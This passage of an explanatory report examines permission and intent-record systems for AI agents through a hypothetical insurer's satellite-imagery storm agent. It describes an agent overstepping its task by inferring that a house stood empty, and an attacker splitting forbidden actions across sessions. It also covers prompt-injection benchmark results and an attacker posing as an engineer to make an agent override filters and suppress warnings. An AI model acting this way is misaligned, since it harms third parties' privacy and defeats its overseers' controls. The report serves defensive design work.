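Narrower tokens don't necessarily limit the total. Suppose the storm agent may buy 40 pictures and gives two other agents tokens for 30 each. Each token allows fewer pictures than the original, but together the two agents could buy 60. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes the same problem when two sub-agents have identical permissions and only one unit remains. The system therefore has to keep a shared count and reserve each picture before an agent orders it.

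Limits can also disappear when one system translates them for another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. If the software turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service will correctly accept a message to Bob. SkyFi's *skyfi:order* scope would also lose the 40 polygons, so the insurer would have to check the order against them before it left the insurer's own software.

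Revoking tokens also involves a trade-off. A provider that verifies a token without contacting anyone may not learn that the insurer has cancelled it. Checking online solves this but slows every request. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases.

### Three plans for the storm agent

Suppose the insurer enforces its record strictly, and the agent asks for a picture of the fallen branches next door. The neighbour's garden lies outside the 40 polygons, so the gateway refuses, however much the picture would improve the assessment. Under AgentCap's default settings, each refusal also multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7. Three refusals in a row reduce it from 0.8 to 0.27, and the system suspends any agent below 0.3. This is sensible when an agent is probing for gaps, but three refusals caused by badly drawn polygons could also get an honest agent suspended.

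Next, the agent orders pictures of one insured house on 5, 12 and 26 October because cloud keeps hiding part of the roof. The polygon has a 5-metre margin for mapping errors, which takes in some of the driveway, and none of the pictures show a car there. A property listing shows that the owner lets the house to holidaymakers. The agent concludes that the house stood empty for most of the month and suggests reducing the claim. Every call passes because the record is used only to check requests, and the agent infers the profile from material it was allowed to see. The ban on vehicle detection doesn't help either, because a model that can interpret pictures doesn't need separate software to recognise an empty driveway.

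The insurer could ban the combination of ordering pictures and reading listings, but this would obstruct honest work on all 40 roofs. The agent could also get around the ban by doing each in a separate session. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants on the system, and the only one that succeeded split a forbidden combination across sessions. A limit on the number of clear pictures of each roof, counted across sessions, would probably do more to prevent the profile.

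Finally, a policyholder reports that the storm has torn the roof off her detached garage. Her policy covers the garage, but the insurer drew its polygons around the houses, so the gateway wrongly blocks the agent from viewing it. Her claim is good evidence that the agent needs the picture, but Zhou and Zhang distinguish such evidence, which can guide choices within a permission, from the authority to enlarge the permission. An employee therefore has to add a forty-first polygon for the garage.

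This may take only a few minutes if the gateway prompts for clarification instead of refusing. But a request to add the neighbour's garden would go to the same employee and look much the same, so she would have to tell the two apart.

### Results under attack

Researchers have mostly tested these systems against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. These tests measure how well a gateway blocks a model that tries to do the wrong thing. Overreach involves no attacker, so the tests don't measure how well a record fits a legitimate task.

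Muruaga assumed an attacker had taken over the model completely. He or she inserted a harmful tool call after the first legitimate one in 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark set in simulated offices, banks, travel services and chat groups. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao let the models decide how to respond to the attacks, and used a second benchmark, InjecAgent, as well as AgentDojo.

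| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Agents | AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| Bounded Agents | AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Bounded Agents | AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| AgentCap with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentCap with GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% |
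| AgentCap with GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| AgentCap with GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% |

Both systems also blocked some legitimate work. With Bounded Agents, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused all actions that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. With AgentCap, the share fell by 2.0 to 7.2 points on tasks without attacks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

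In Muruaga's main test, 18 attacks succeeded, and 14 of these used the same kind of action as the legitimate task, such as adding a calendar event. Sensing agents could be open to similar misuse, because a proper and an improper look at a roof are also the same kind of action. On InjecAgent, Bounded Agents blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4 per cent of attacks that needed only one permitted action got through. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden combinations, the success rate for stealing data rose from zero to 39.9 per cent.

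The garage problem also appears in these tests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a language model wrote the rules for each task. When there were no attacks, Progent completed 68 per cent of tasks and AgentCap completed 78 per cent, partly because Progent's rules often allowed only the details that the model had anticipated. But the two researchers had written AgentCap's rules themselves after reading descriptions of the tasks. Like the exact tool lists that worked well in the experiments with office agents, these rules depended on someone knowing the work in advance.

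Zhu and Wang tested whether models could write the records. Three open-weight models identified the right kind of action for 73 to 85 per cent of requests, but the exact limits on resources for only 18 to 58 per cent. Newer models may do better. In the insurer's record, the action "order a picture" is easy to identify, but the neighbours' protection depends on the limits.

The same models then attempted complete tasks. In 198 runs with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request but carried out none of them. In 108 ordinary runs, it completed no task outright and produced 36 drafts for a person to approve. Many of the other runs failed because the models wrote faulty tool calls. Zhu and Wang applied stricter limits to the saved results, which removed all 40 improper drafts but also 21 of the 36 useful ones.

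### A satellite agent under pressure

In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) tested an agent they had designed for SkyWatch, a platform for satellite and aerial images. Over five turns, another model tried to make the agent produce faulty or excessive catalogue requests, adopt an inappropriate tone or topic, or depart from its task. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as a success.

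When the agent was protected only by safety instructions in its prompt, the average scores were low: 0.09 for catalogue requests, 0.22 for tone and 0.19 for wandering off. The highest scores were 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0. In a few cases, an attacker posing as an engineer persuaded the agent to add settings that would override all filters, suppress warnings and allow 9,999 retries.

A separate guard that intercepted every message reduced all the scores to zero. Gao and colleagues found it too rigid for normal conversation and used the weaker protection for their remaining experiments. They don't report how many ordinary requests it blocked, so it's hard to judge whether the extra safety was worth the inconvenience.

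The tests cover the form of requests and the direction of the conversation, but not whether a picture serves a proper purpose. Successful attackers often asked for satellite data and then for a story about misusing it, such as stalking someone. A real stalker could leave out the story and ask only for pictures of a house, giving a guard like this little to detect. An intent record that lists the permitted polygons would block that request, unless the stalker had also written the record.

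### When people write their own rules

Operators could instead set the limits themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

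One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40 per cent of overreach, compared with 60 per cent for those who approved every action and 54 per cent for those with the model. The 20-point gap was statistically reliable, but the 14-point gap was not once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

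The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask". Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions put to them, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided everything. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests, but Yan didn't test this. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" didn't face those requests again.

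The rule on private information is the closest to a limit on sensing. It covered two actions, both overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the task required. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". When the agent asked, 17 of 23 people let it read their private messages. For other rules, "never" blocked 11 required actions across the group.

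The day was simulated, and people might be more careful with their real bank accounts. But they were deciding about their own information, while the insurer's employee would be deciding about a neighbour's garden, with a claim to settle and nothing of her own at stake. Asking her protects the neighbour only if she is willing to refuse, and South also warns that people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex.

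### Translating a purpose into patterns

Checking permissions is now fast. Bounded Agents decided in less than a millisecond on an ordinary laptop processor, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a system that checked 5,400 chains of delegated authority at about 0.22 milliseconds per step. The paper argues that the missing element is a shared vocabulary for what the permissions cover.

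The storm record shows that this is difficult because a task's wording can be ambiguous. "50 centimetres" could mean the width of a pixel or the smallest object a viewer can make out. "No people" could forbid any picture with a person in it, any picture in which someone is recognisable, or any use of software to detect people. A satellite picture of a street might break the first of these rules but comply with the other two. Someone has to choose which meaning applies, and the gateway will enforce that choice even if it is a poor one.

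Software can do some of this translation, but not reliably. Yan built a program that reads the descriptions of tools and sorts them by the consequences of using them, so that one rule can cover tools from many companies. It failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent.

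Other programs can look for contradictions between permissions. AgentCap's analyser found that an agent could never use its permission to delete a customer's record, because doing so first required another permission that it wasn't allowed to hold at the same time. A similar check could find a drone flight that required a satellite picture the agent had no permission to buy. But it couldn't detect that a polygon surrounded the wrong house or that a fair insurance assessment never required a drone.

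A record can also fit a plan perfectly even if the plan is too intrusive. Zhou and Zhang recommend comparing all the plans that would do the job well enough before deciding what to permit. For the insurer, one such plan would be to ask policyholders for photographs.

The insurer can change the record whenever it likes, just as it can change a geofence around the agent. If it had to file each record and every later change with a regulator, the regulator could at least see when the insurer added the neighbour's garden and ask why.
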